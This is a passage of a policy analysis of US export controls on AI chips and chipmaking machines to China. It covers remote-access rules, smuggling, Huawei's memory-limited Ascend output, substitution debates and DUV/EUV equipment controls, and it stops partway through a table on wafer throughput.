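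"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. A B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, and that many B300s would fill three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

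That is far too little to train a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips. It is more useful for inference, which means running finished models. The rule adds up the compute of data centres linked to work as a unit, but it appears to treat unconnected ones separately. If 20 unconnected operators each rented 700 H100s to Chinese customers, none would cross the threshold, and the customers would have 14,000 chips for inference.

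The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media user. The bureau does not consider them a comparable threat, but operators will have to distinguish this work from AI training on the same kinds of chip. The restriction applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. King's estimate concerns American cloud capacity, so the size of this gap depends on how much of that capacity is in the United States.

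The rule could affect Chinese developers sooner than a ban on chip sales would, because it can cut off their access to chips that are already running. Data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that the bureau's main leverage over them is the supply of new chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of past arrangements "significant but contestable", so owners who need no more American chips may challenge them.

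The second part of the rule targets smuggling by requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and the bureau warns that governments which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. Smugglers can still move to a sixth country, though they would need new buyers, warehouses and paperwork.

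### Checks that could start within a year

These rules depend on knowing where chips are and who uses them. Some checks need no new technology. The November rule already requires data centres, foundries and exporters to look into who owns their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Inspectors can also visit a data centre and count the chips if the host government lets them in.

Timing checks could plausibly follow within about a year, because they need software and a few trusted servers but no new type of chip. A server sends a message to an AI chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that cannot leave the chip. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within *t* milliseconds is at most

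100 × *t* kilometres

away. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The remaining option is to keep the chip offline, which helps only if nobody has to account for silent chips.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, so a timing check would detect smuggling but not rental. To monitor rental, governments could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and record how much compute each one uses. This would require a law and some administration, and banks already do something similar. A check that revealed what a chip was computing would probably take longer to introduce, since it might require a new generation of hardware.

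### The smallest of three limits

If chip controls closed every one of these routes, China would depend on its own production. Huawei needs three things for each AI chip it makes: working logic dies, memory and a place on a packaging line. Whichever is scarcest sets its output:

chips = *y* × min(*D* / *d*, *M* / *m*, *P*).

*D* is the number of working logic dies available in a year, and *d* is the number in each chip. *M* and *m* are the same quantities for HBM stacks. *P* is the number of chips the packaging lines can handle, and *y* is the share of packaged chips that work.

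Huawei's Ascend 950DT, planned for launch in the last quarter of 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and its smaller version has four 24-gigabyte HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* assumes in its baseline that Ascend dies use at most 20,000 of the 60,000 advanced wafers SMIC can make each month in 2026. About 143 dies of this size fit on a wafer. If half of them work, 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 17 million good dies a year.

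| Limit | Basis | 950DTs it would allow in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 20,000 wafers a month, half the dies working, two per chip | 8.6 million, before packaging losses |
| Packaging | All the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce | At least 1.5 million |
| Chinese-made HBM | Epoch AI's estimate for the two Chinese suppliers | 240,000 |

Memory is the limit by a wide margin. Even if only a tenth of SMIC's dies worked, SMIC could supply seven times as many pairs of dies as the available Chinese HBM could support. More lithography machines would not have increased 950DT output in 2026, but another four stacks of HBM would have allowed one more 950DT if the packaging succeeded.

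By the same calculation, if Washington lifted the HBM controls, as Triolo proposes, Huawei could use all of those dies. If packaging kept up, its output could reach about 4 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly five times what Epoch AI expects for 2026. Huawei could not buy that much memory soon, because HBM is short worldwide, and even Nvidia is planning less memory for next year's flagship chip than it once intended. But the size of the potential increase supports McGuire's concern about relaxing the controls.

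### Huawei's ways around the memory shortage

Huawei will nevertheless make far more than 240,000 AI chips this year. Epoch AI's *Huawei's Roadmap to 2031* estimates how many chips Huawei can make with each kind of memory it can get. The chip numbers below are Epoch AI's, and the compute column follows from its performance figures, which put an Ascend 950 at about half an H100.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
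|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 950PR probably uses memory close to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones, which CXMT already made in large amounts. This memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei reserves the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model reads the user's request. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer piece by piece and has to read its weights again for each piece, so slow memory slows decode much more. The memory shortage thus leaves China with chips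 that handle prefill well but not decode.

The stockpile of foreign memory will soon be gone. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of 13 million foreign stacks of 16 gigabytes each, or about 166 million gigabytes. It subtracts 122 million gigabytes for 300,000 older Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including the memory in the fifth of chips lost in packaging. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Smuggled memory used in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

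The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is very uncertain. If Huawei had received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 chips. SemiAnalysis, which expected the stock to run out by the end of 2025, may therefore have used only slightly different assumptions from Epoch AI.

The amount of smuggled HBM is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung's memory and treated their unusually high revenue as a sign of smuggling, a method it calls highly speculative. Its estimate for 2026 implies that Huawei gets a little over $100 million worth of smuggled HBM. To test how much smuggling could matter, Epoch AI also considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide. That HBM would cost more than $40 billion, far more than Amodei thought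 smugglers could hide, and would raise Huawei's output to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Under 4 percent of Nvidia's output

Epoch AI compares the two companies by multiplying the number of each type of chip by its performance. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are just under 4 percent of that, and at most 6 percent within the estimate's range. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would have produced about half a percent of Nvidia's total.

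The forecast to 2028 depends on how fast CXMT expands. Epoch AI uses figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT's wafer starts for HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The forecast assumes that Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75 to 65 percent as Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that a second supplier, XMC, provides a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it to Huawei. Huawei would then produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

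Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip. Ascends completed in 2026 therefore contain memory that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, before most of this year's expansion. If CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month in December 2026, as forecast, those wafers will not become AI chips until May 2027.

Epoch AI attributes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute to Huawei, which would put the country's total output at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Including the other chipmakers on both sides would not clearly improve China's share, because Google and AMD also design AI chips that American companies use.

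H100-equivalents also measure only theoretical arithmetic performance. If memory bandwidth matters more, as it does in decode (when a model generates its output), Huawei's share from Chinese HBM rises to 1.4 percent in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. But Huawei's weaker software makes its chips less useful in practice. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and returned to Nvidia.

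Larger systems would not change China's total computing power either. Huawei planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 linked Ascend chips this year, and Epoch AI considers such systems the area where Huawei competes best. Linking chips lets them work on one model together, but each chip still needs its own dies, memory and packaging.

### Why the forecasts differ

SemiAnalysis sounds much more optimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI does, but their figures don't conflict. SemiAnalysis was counting logic dies, which are plentiful, while Epoch AI was counting finished chips, which also need memory. SemiAnalysis wrote that if SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Ascends, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, and that China was on course to meet a large domestic demand for them. Using that die count to forecast China's compute would overestimate it many times over.

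Grunewald's forecast for Huawei's domestic chips looks lower than Epoch AI's. His 80,000 B300-equivalents are some 180,000 H100-equivalents, about a fifth of Epoch AI's total. Much of the difference is probably due to which chips each counts. He expected the HBM shortage to hold back the 910C and similar chips, and Epoch AI's estimate for chips with newly acquired HBM, Chinese or smuggled, is 160,000, close to his. The rest of its total comes from the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and from the old stockpile. Some of those 910Cs may also contain TSMC dies, which Grunewald puts in a separate category.

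The stockpile can be used only once, but Huawei can keep making chips with weaker memory. Its published plans to 2029 don't include another chip of this kind, though Epoch AI thinks a bad enough shortage could lead Huawei to change them. If Huawei made 750,000 more 950PRs in 2027, it would add nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents of prefill capacity that a forecast based on Chinese HBM leaves out.

### From scarce memory to weak chips

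Memory will not remain the main limit for ever. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei, counting only Chinese HBM, into two factors:

lead = (ratio of usable HBM) × (ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM).

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its lead in total compute is nearly 200 to one. In 2028 it has 11 times as much usable HBM and gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its lead is about 100 to one. By then, weak chips hold Huawei back almost as much as scarce memory does, and if CXMT keeps expanding, weak chips will become the larger problem by about 2030.

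The figure for 2028 depends partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip, which it has yet to decide. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, although early reports put it at about 1,000. If Nvidia went back to the larger amount, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's lead would fall to roughly 25 to one.

Huawei's chips are weaker mainly because SMIC cannot print circuits as fine as TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines and Chinese replacements are unlikely before then. Huawei says it will double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. SMIC's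 next process is only about 20 percent denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Either would use up more of SMIC's current surplus of wafers.

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on another. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans to use the method in an Ascend AI chip in 2030. The main difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. A stack needs two good dies, so without testing before bonding, about half of the phone stacks would work but little more than 1 percent of the large ones. Huawei can reduce this loss by using smaller dies or testing them before bonding. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

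Even if Chinese memory production grew very fast, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia. In an Epoch AI scenario, Chinese companies start 18 times as many HBM wafers a month at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That would still be at least 14 times Huawei's 2026 output, and cutting off foreign memory would by then achieve much less than it does today. Further growth would depend more on how many working logic dies SMIC could make, and therefore on its stock of lithography machines.

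## Whether denying chips speeds up China's own chip industry

Before Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, the company warned officials in a document that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Nvidia stayed shut out. According to The Wire China, which has seen the document, it gave no timeframe and did not mention the performance gap between the two companies' chips.

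Those omissions matter, because Huawei would probably have grown in any case. The claim has to be that denial brings Chinese chips of a given quality, in a given volume, sooner than continued sales would. If Chinese makers reach that level in year *D* with denial and in year *S* with continued sales, denial has brought it forward by

*S* − *D* years.

The effect of denial on China's chip industry can only be estimated, because nobody can observe how fast the industry would have grown without it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, a rise of 60 percent. If that revenue would have grown by 30 percent a year with Nvidia in the market, Huawei would have needed about 21 months to reach $12 billion instead of 12, so denial would have saved it about nine months. If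 it would have grown by 50 percent a year anyway, denial would have saved about two months.

### How a ban could help Chinese chipmakers

Denying chips most obviously helps China's chipmakers by guaranteeing them demand. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* points out that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private companies that want the best tools they can get, which means Nvidia's chips. The argument is that without those, they turn to Huawei or Cambricon. Chipmakers that can count on such customers can risk building more capacity. By contrast, before SMIC started 14-nanometre production, AnandTech wondered who would buy its chips.

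Sales also pay for research, and engineers learn to raise yields by processing wafers. But if a fab is already running at full capacity, extra orders won't give its engineers more wafers to learn from until it expands.

Software can improve without extra wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and the CANN platform, and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered V4 within hours. CANN now has more than four million developers, though it is still much smaller than Nvidia's CUDA.

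This switch slows developers at first. DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips delayed its next model, according to SemiAnalysis. AMD's experience suggests that progress may be slow. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, noted that AMD matches Nvidia's chips on paper but has less than 5 percent of the market because developers prefer Nvidia's software, according to TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025). Just Security calls the burden of switching significant but surmountable, and reports that Huawei is also investing in ways to run Nvidia's CUDA software on other companies' chips.

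A ban can also lead a government to spend more. In April 2018, Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (Gregory Allen, CSIS, late 2024) describes how Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. Beijing changed its semiconductor policy and told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the industry.

Continued sales might also push Chinese chipmakers to improve. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* argues that Chinese companies that can use the H200 will know how good a chip can be and press local suppliers to match it. Allen gives a stronger example from the car industry. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in 2018, and its Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, from suppliers that also serve Tesla's Chinese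 competitors. But Tesla taught those suppliers by working with them, whereas Nvidia's chips arrive finished from Taiwan.

### Huawei's rise and Nvidia's fall

The best evidence that Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's comes from the market researcher IDC. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report on IDC's data, says Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000, enough to replace about half of the roughly 530,000 chips by which Nvidia's shipments fell, though not half of their computing power. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks sold more than the year before.

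IDC gives Nvidia a 34 percent share and Huawei 28 percent, which conflicts with Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had dropped to zero. IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's share. They are very unlikely to be H200s, because Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July.

Chinese makers now have about half of their home market by number of chips, but they seem to have much less by value. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites an estimate that China provides 6 percent of the world's AI chip supply and accounts for 20 to 30 percent of demand. If China exports few of its chips, its makers meet only 20 to 30 percent of its needs. Nvidia also still dominates the most demanding work, training leading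 models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

Huawei's revenue forecast is based on orders it has already received from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But Tom's Hardware also reports that the price of Huawei's 950PR chip has risen by about 20 percent, so some of the growth from $7.5 billion to $12 billion may come from higher prices rather than more chips.

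### CXMT and the memory shortage

The memory maker CXMT has grown even faster. Zhang reports revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, 613 percent more than a year earlier. CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, credited more capacity, a faster start-up of new production and higher prices during the shortage of DRAM (the standard working memory in computers) that began in 2025.

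Cao did not say how much each factor contributed, but prices must have mattered a great deal. CXMT's revenue was about 7.1 times the previous year's, so even if its output had doubled, its average price would have had to rise about 3.6-fold.

Chip controls explain little of that. They don't stop anyone from selling ordinary DRAM to China, and the shortage raises the prices that Samsung and SK Hynix charge too. The American restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does give CXMT a protected market, because Huawei can't legally buy advanced HBM elsewhere. But that restriction is separate from the ban on Nvidia's chips, and HBM was still a small business for CXMT at the start of the year. The shortage may help Chinese AI chips by giving CXMT money to expand its HBM production, but it would do so even if Washington had never restricted AI chips.

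The smaller chip designers are growing fast but still have little revenue. Moore Threads grew almost 19-fold in a year and MetaX almost fivefold, yet their combined revenue in the third quarter was only about $460 million. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in roughly the same months, according to AsiaOne, although most H200s meant for China were stuck in Hong Kong.

### An older plan and a limit on output

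Allen's main reply to the substitution claim is that Beijing wanted to replace foreign suppliers long before the ZTE case. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In September 2015, the technical roadmap for "Made in China 2025", an industrial programme, set detailed targets, including domestic immersion lithography machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030.

Because setting a target doesn't guarantee progress, Allen also looks at where China advanced. He cites a September 2024 review by Bernstein Research, which found that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. The difficulty of each technology predicted progress better than the severity of export controls did. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, without pressure from American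 controls.

Allen does not deny that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies more eager to replace American products, but he argues that eagerness alone doesn't produce chips. The ZTE case may well have increased subsidies, and one of his own examples of earlier support, $1.3 billion for the toolmaker Naura in 2021, came three years after that case. But the state's investment fund had already backed another toolmaker, AMEC, in 2015.

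The more immediate limit is on what Chinese makers can produce. Their sales in any year are roughly

sales = the smaller of demand and output,

and a ban on foreign chips raises only demand. Huawei cannot fill its orders now, mainly because it lacks HBM, so another customer would not get it to ship one more chip this year.

Over several years, however, unmet demand can lead to more output. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two fabs of its own and that SMIC aims to increase its advanced capacity fivefold within two years. High prices and full order books make such plans easier to finance. Their success depends on whether the companies can get chipmaking machines, so the substitution claim is much stronger if equipment controls are loose.

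Even if China made more chips, they might not be good or cheap. The Asia Society estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. It argues that the controls forced Chinese companies to adopt inferior alternatives during a critical period. Triolo, who works for the same organisation, argues the opposite.

Huawei's limited output also limits how much chip sales to China could slow China's own industry, because those sales can't displace more chips than Huawei is able to make. In August 2025, Heim expected Huawei to produce 200,000 Ascends that year, while Nvidia was trying to ship 700,000 to 1 million H20s to China. Even if the H20s had driven Huawei out of the market altogether, China would have ended up with at least 500,000 more chips that year. IDC's count of Huawei's shipments suggests that Heim's figure was too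 low, or that he left out Ascends with dies from TSMC.

### What happened when Washington allowed sales

American policy on the H20 and H200 changed several times in 2025 and 2026. These changes were close to a natural experiment, because they showed how Beijing responded when chips it had been unable to buy went back on sale.

| Date | American decision | Response in China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | No H20s on offer |
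| July and August 2025 | Allows H20 sales again, in return for a share of the revenue | Officials warn of security risks, and in September bar large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips |
| 8 December 2025 | Announces H200 sales to approved buyers | No general import approval |
| January 2026 | Replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review | Almost no deliveries by mid-July |
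| By May 2026 | Approves ten Chinese buyers | Officials offer limited numbers for training in July, and the first chips arrive in August |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to AI chips, but keeps the H200 policy | Large-scale imports still blocked, and Nvidia stops shipping |

Washington made these changes for reasons other than testing whether Chinese chips would replace American ones. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume chip sales in 2025 to restart China's shipments of rare earths. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that fear of Huawei did play a part in the H200 decision, but thinks that Huawei is falling further behind.

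Chinese companies wanted the chips. Newsio's *Nvidia can sell the more advanced H200 AI chip to China* (2025) quotes an analyst who told CNBC in December 2025 that the "big Chinese tech companies will want to use Nvidia and AMD if possible." AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

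Beijing still held the chips back. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it stopped production to wait for Chinese import approval and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips. Huang said later that month that approvals had come and production would restart, but large-scale imports never followed. For a time, the two governments' rules left Chinese buyers nowhere to use the chips, because American regulators required them to use H200s inside China while Beijing had told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad.

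The number of chips affected is uncertain. Reuters' sources counted about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, but Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would pay for only about 64,000 at server prices from a year ago. Nvidia may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the count may be too high.

Too few chips reached Chinese data centres to measure how much large sales would slow Huawei. But Huawei grew in 2026 while American policy allowed H20 and H200 exports. Much of its protection that year therefore came from Beijing, and not all of its new revenue can be attributed to American denial.

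In *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, a letter written a week after the September 2025 ban, the AI researcher Andrew Ng interpreted Beijing's behaviour differently. He argued that China had greatly increased its chip research and investment in response to American restrictions, and that it could now refuse Nvidia's chips because that effort was working. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) likewise describes the H200 decision as too late, because Beijing had already switched to promoting domestic chips.

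If Ng is right, denial had already sped up China's chip industry before Washington relented. But for most of the period when denial is supposed to have built up Huawei, Chinese companies could legally buy weakened Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department itself described the first of these as offering "nearly comparable" capability for training (CSIS 2025). Fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips may have driven investment more than actually losing it did. A new licence would do little to remove that fear, since the next administration can revoke it.

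In July, according to reports cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, the companies were to give priority to Chinese chips. Exports on these terms do little to slow China's switch to domestic chips, because Beijing admits foreign chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst and protects the market where Huawei sells most.

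A better test may come from Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that American rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, worth over $35 billion at list price, almost three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips this year. If Beijing lets the cards in and companies use them for inference, Huawei will face real competition at home, although, judging by its order book, it could still sell whatever it makes. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling their disputes over AI chips (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

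### The same question about chipmaking machines

Critics of equipment controls make a similar argument. William Reinsch and colleagues write in CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (November 2024) that broad American restrictions have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American machines. As a result, they write, Chinese fabs plan their production lines to avoid needing any American toolmaker, a practice they call "design-out." Reinsch and Junusova (2025) extended the argument to chip design software in the same series.

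Reinsch and colleagues expect fabs to replace American machines both with Chinese ones and with machines from other foreign suppliers. If a fab buys a Japanese machine instead of an American one, an American company loses a sale, but Chinese toolmakers gain nothing. The paper counts both kinds of replacement as harm because it is mainly concerned with American technology leadership. A switch to Japanese machines affects China's compute by weakening the control, and Washington can respond by persuading Japan to adopt the same rules.

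Allen agrees that fear of American controls changed Chinese behaviour. In 2019, when no significant American control applied to it, the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on this. Allen concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits, because Chinese companies prepare for the worst either way.

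His data on Chinese toolmakers do not show a boom that began with the controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed companies grew extremely fast from 2015 onward. That growth slowed somewhat after 2021, even though the strictest rules came in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that fabs in China bought, though Bernstein puts the share at 15 percent.

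Allen admits that these figures leave room for doubt. They omit Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries and the lithography company Shanghai Microelectronics, which are among the companies most likely to have responded to the controls. Chinese fabs were also stockpiling foreign machines, which may have held back orders for local ones. The data stop in 2024, before the sharp rise in the share of Chinese-made machines that the R Street Institute reported for 2025. Stricter American rules in December 2024 may have contributed to that rise, but so may Beijing's instructions. Bresnick reports that officials have told fabs to buy half their tools from Chinese makers.

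Continued sales of foreign machines do not seem to have held Chinese toolmakers back either. Allen finds that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Chinese toolmakers also grew rapidly over that period. Before October 2022, foreign companies directly helped their Chinese customers advance. They could train Chinese engineers and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese fabs.

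Beijing kept out most H200s but let Chinese fabs buy so many foreign chipmaking machines that some were still uninstalled in 2024. This makes sense for a government that wants its own chip industry, because imported AI chips compete with Huawei's chips, which imported machines help SMIC make.

The substitution objection applies to both chip and equipment bans, but not equally. A chip ban sends customers to Chinese chipmakers, which can make more AI chips as soon as they have the machines and memory. An equipment ban creates customers for Chinese toolmakers, but it also takes machines away from Chinese chipmakers. Selling machines to hold back the toolmakers would give SMIC more capacity in the meantime.

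Suppose a Chinese company would have a good substitute for some machine in 2036 if imports continued, and in 2034 if a ban started in 2027. SMIC would lack the machine for seven years. The ban could not begin to help China until 2034, and even then SMIC would first have to make up for the machines it had missed. A chip ban that brought Huawei's output forward by two years would also deprive China of imports at first, but Huawei could start to replace them much sooner.

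Bernstein's finding supports this, since China was ahead of its targets in making chips and behind in making the tools. The same effort should produce Chinese AI chips sooner than Chinese lithography machines. Equipment controls can keep much of that effort from producing chips by limiting how far SMIC and CXMT can expand. Washington has tried to protect the equipment controls in a similar way, by barring Chinese toolmakers since October 2022 from buying American components or expert help. Allen thinks this may be one reason their growth slowed.

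## Whether equipment controls hold long enough to work

A ban on a chipmaking machine takes years to reduce China's AI compute, and its effect starts to fade once Chinese fabs can buy a good enough machine at home. It also achieves little while they have spare machines from before the ban. But a Chinese-made machine also takes time to add compute, because a fab has to install it, tune the process and make chips with it, just as with a foreign one.

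Suppose a ban starts in year *t*, and stockpiled machines let fabs keep expanding for another *G* years. Chinese replacements go on sale in quantity in year *S*, and the lag is *L* years for either kind of machine. China's shortfall in compute then begins at *t* + *G* + *L* and stops growing at *S* + *L*, so it grows for

*S* − *t* − *G*

years. The lag determines when those years fall but not how many there are. If the stockpile lasts until the replacement is ready, the ban achieves nothing.

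The EUV ban does well by this measure. It began in 2019, before China had any EUV machines, and Epoch AI thinks a Chinese replacement is unlikely before 2030. Controls on immersion machines began later, after Chinese fabs had bought many of them, and SMIC is already testing a Chinese-made one.

### EUV machines stayed out, immersion machines did not

Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported in November that ASML had never shipped an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers instead bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and probably have more than 300 in operation, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*.

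That buying began after the first Dutch limits on these machines took effect. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024 for $5–7 billion, or $55–78 million each. At those prices, $13 billion would buy 170 to 230 machines, more than half of a fleet of 300. This is a rough estimate because some of the money may have bought cheaper DUV machines that don't use water.

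The buying was possible partly because the allies moved slowly. Washington restricted equipment in October 2022 and reached an informal agreement with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the Netherlands extended its rules to more immersion machines, and to measurement and inspection tools, in September 2024. That gave Chinese fabs almost two years to stock up. Fabs could also import a permitted machine and upgrade it later. In December 2024 Washington restricted software that adapts DUV machines for multi-patterning, but Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools for making 7-nanometre chips on older ASML models.

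Other machines reached advanced fabs through companies that were not on the Entity List. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. One fab was on the list and made advanced chips. The other could import most foreign machines because it declared only older processes. In another case, an unlisted start-up called Pengjin High-Tech was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips that belongs to Huawei's network of fabs.

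Patel and colleagues estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. More than half of its machines came from American companies, some of which used factories abroad. Lam Research, for example, could not ship a certain etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab, but it could legally ship the same chamber from Malaysia if no Americans took part.

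The December 2024 rule closed some of these gaps, but a new company can start buying before officials notice it. Patel and colleagues therefore want regulators to treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable. In April 2026, the American Enterprise Institute similarly proposed that regulators presume denial of export licenses for the whole country. It would define the restricted machines by measurable properties, such as how accurately they line up one exposure with the next, so exporters would not need to know what the buyer planned to make.

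### How many wafers 90 machines could print

The American Enterprise Institute tried to work out how much the machines bought in 2024 could produce. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide that year, 129 of which were immersion machines of the kind that can make 7-nanometre chips. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion sales, which gives about 90 machines. Most were of a type that exposes 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At the lower speed, a machine that never stopped would make

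275 × 8,760 ≈ 2.4 million

passes a year, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. Ninety such machines would make about 216 million.

The number of wafers this allows depends on how many passes each one needs. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and an immersion machine has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. If the other 68 layers take one pass each, a wafer needs 92 to 116 passes. The figure of 80 may already include the repeat exposures, so the table shows that case too.

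| Passes per wafer | Wafers a year if the machines never stop | Wafers a year if they expose wafers half the time |
|---|---|---|
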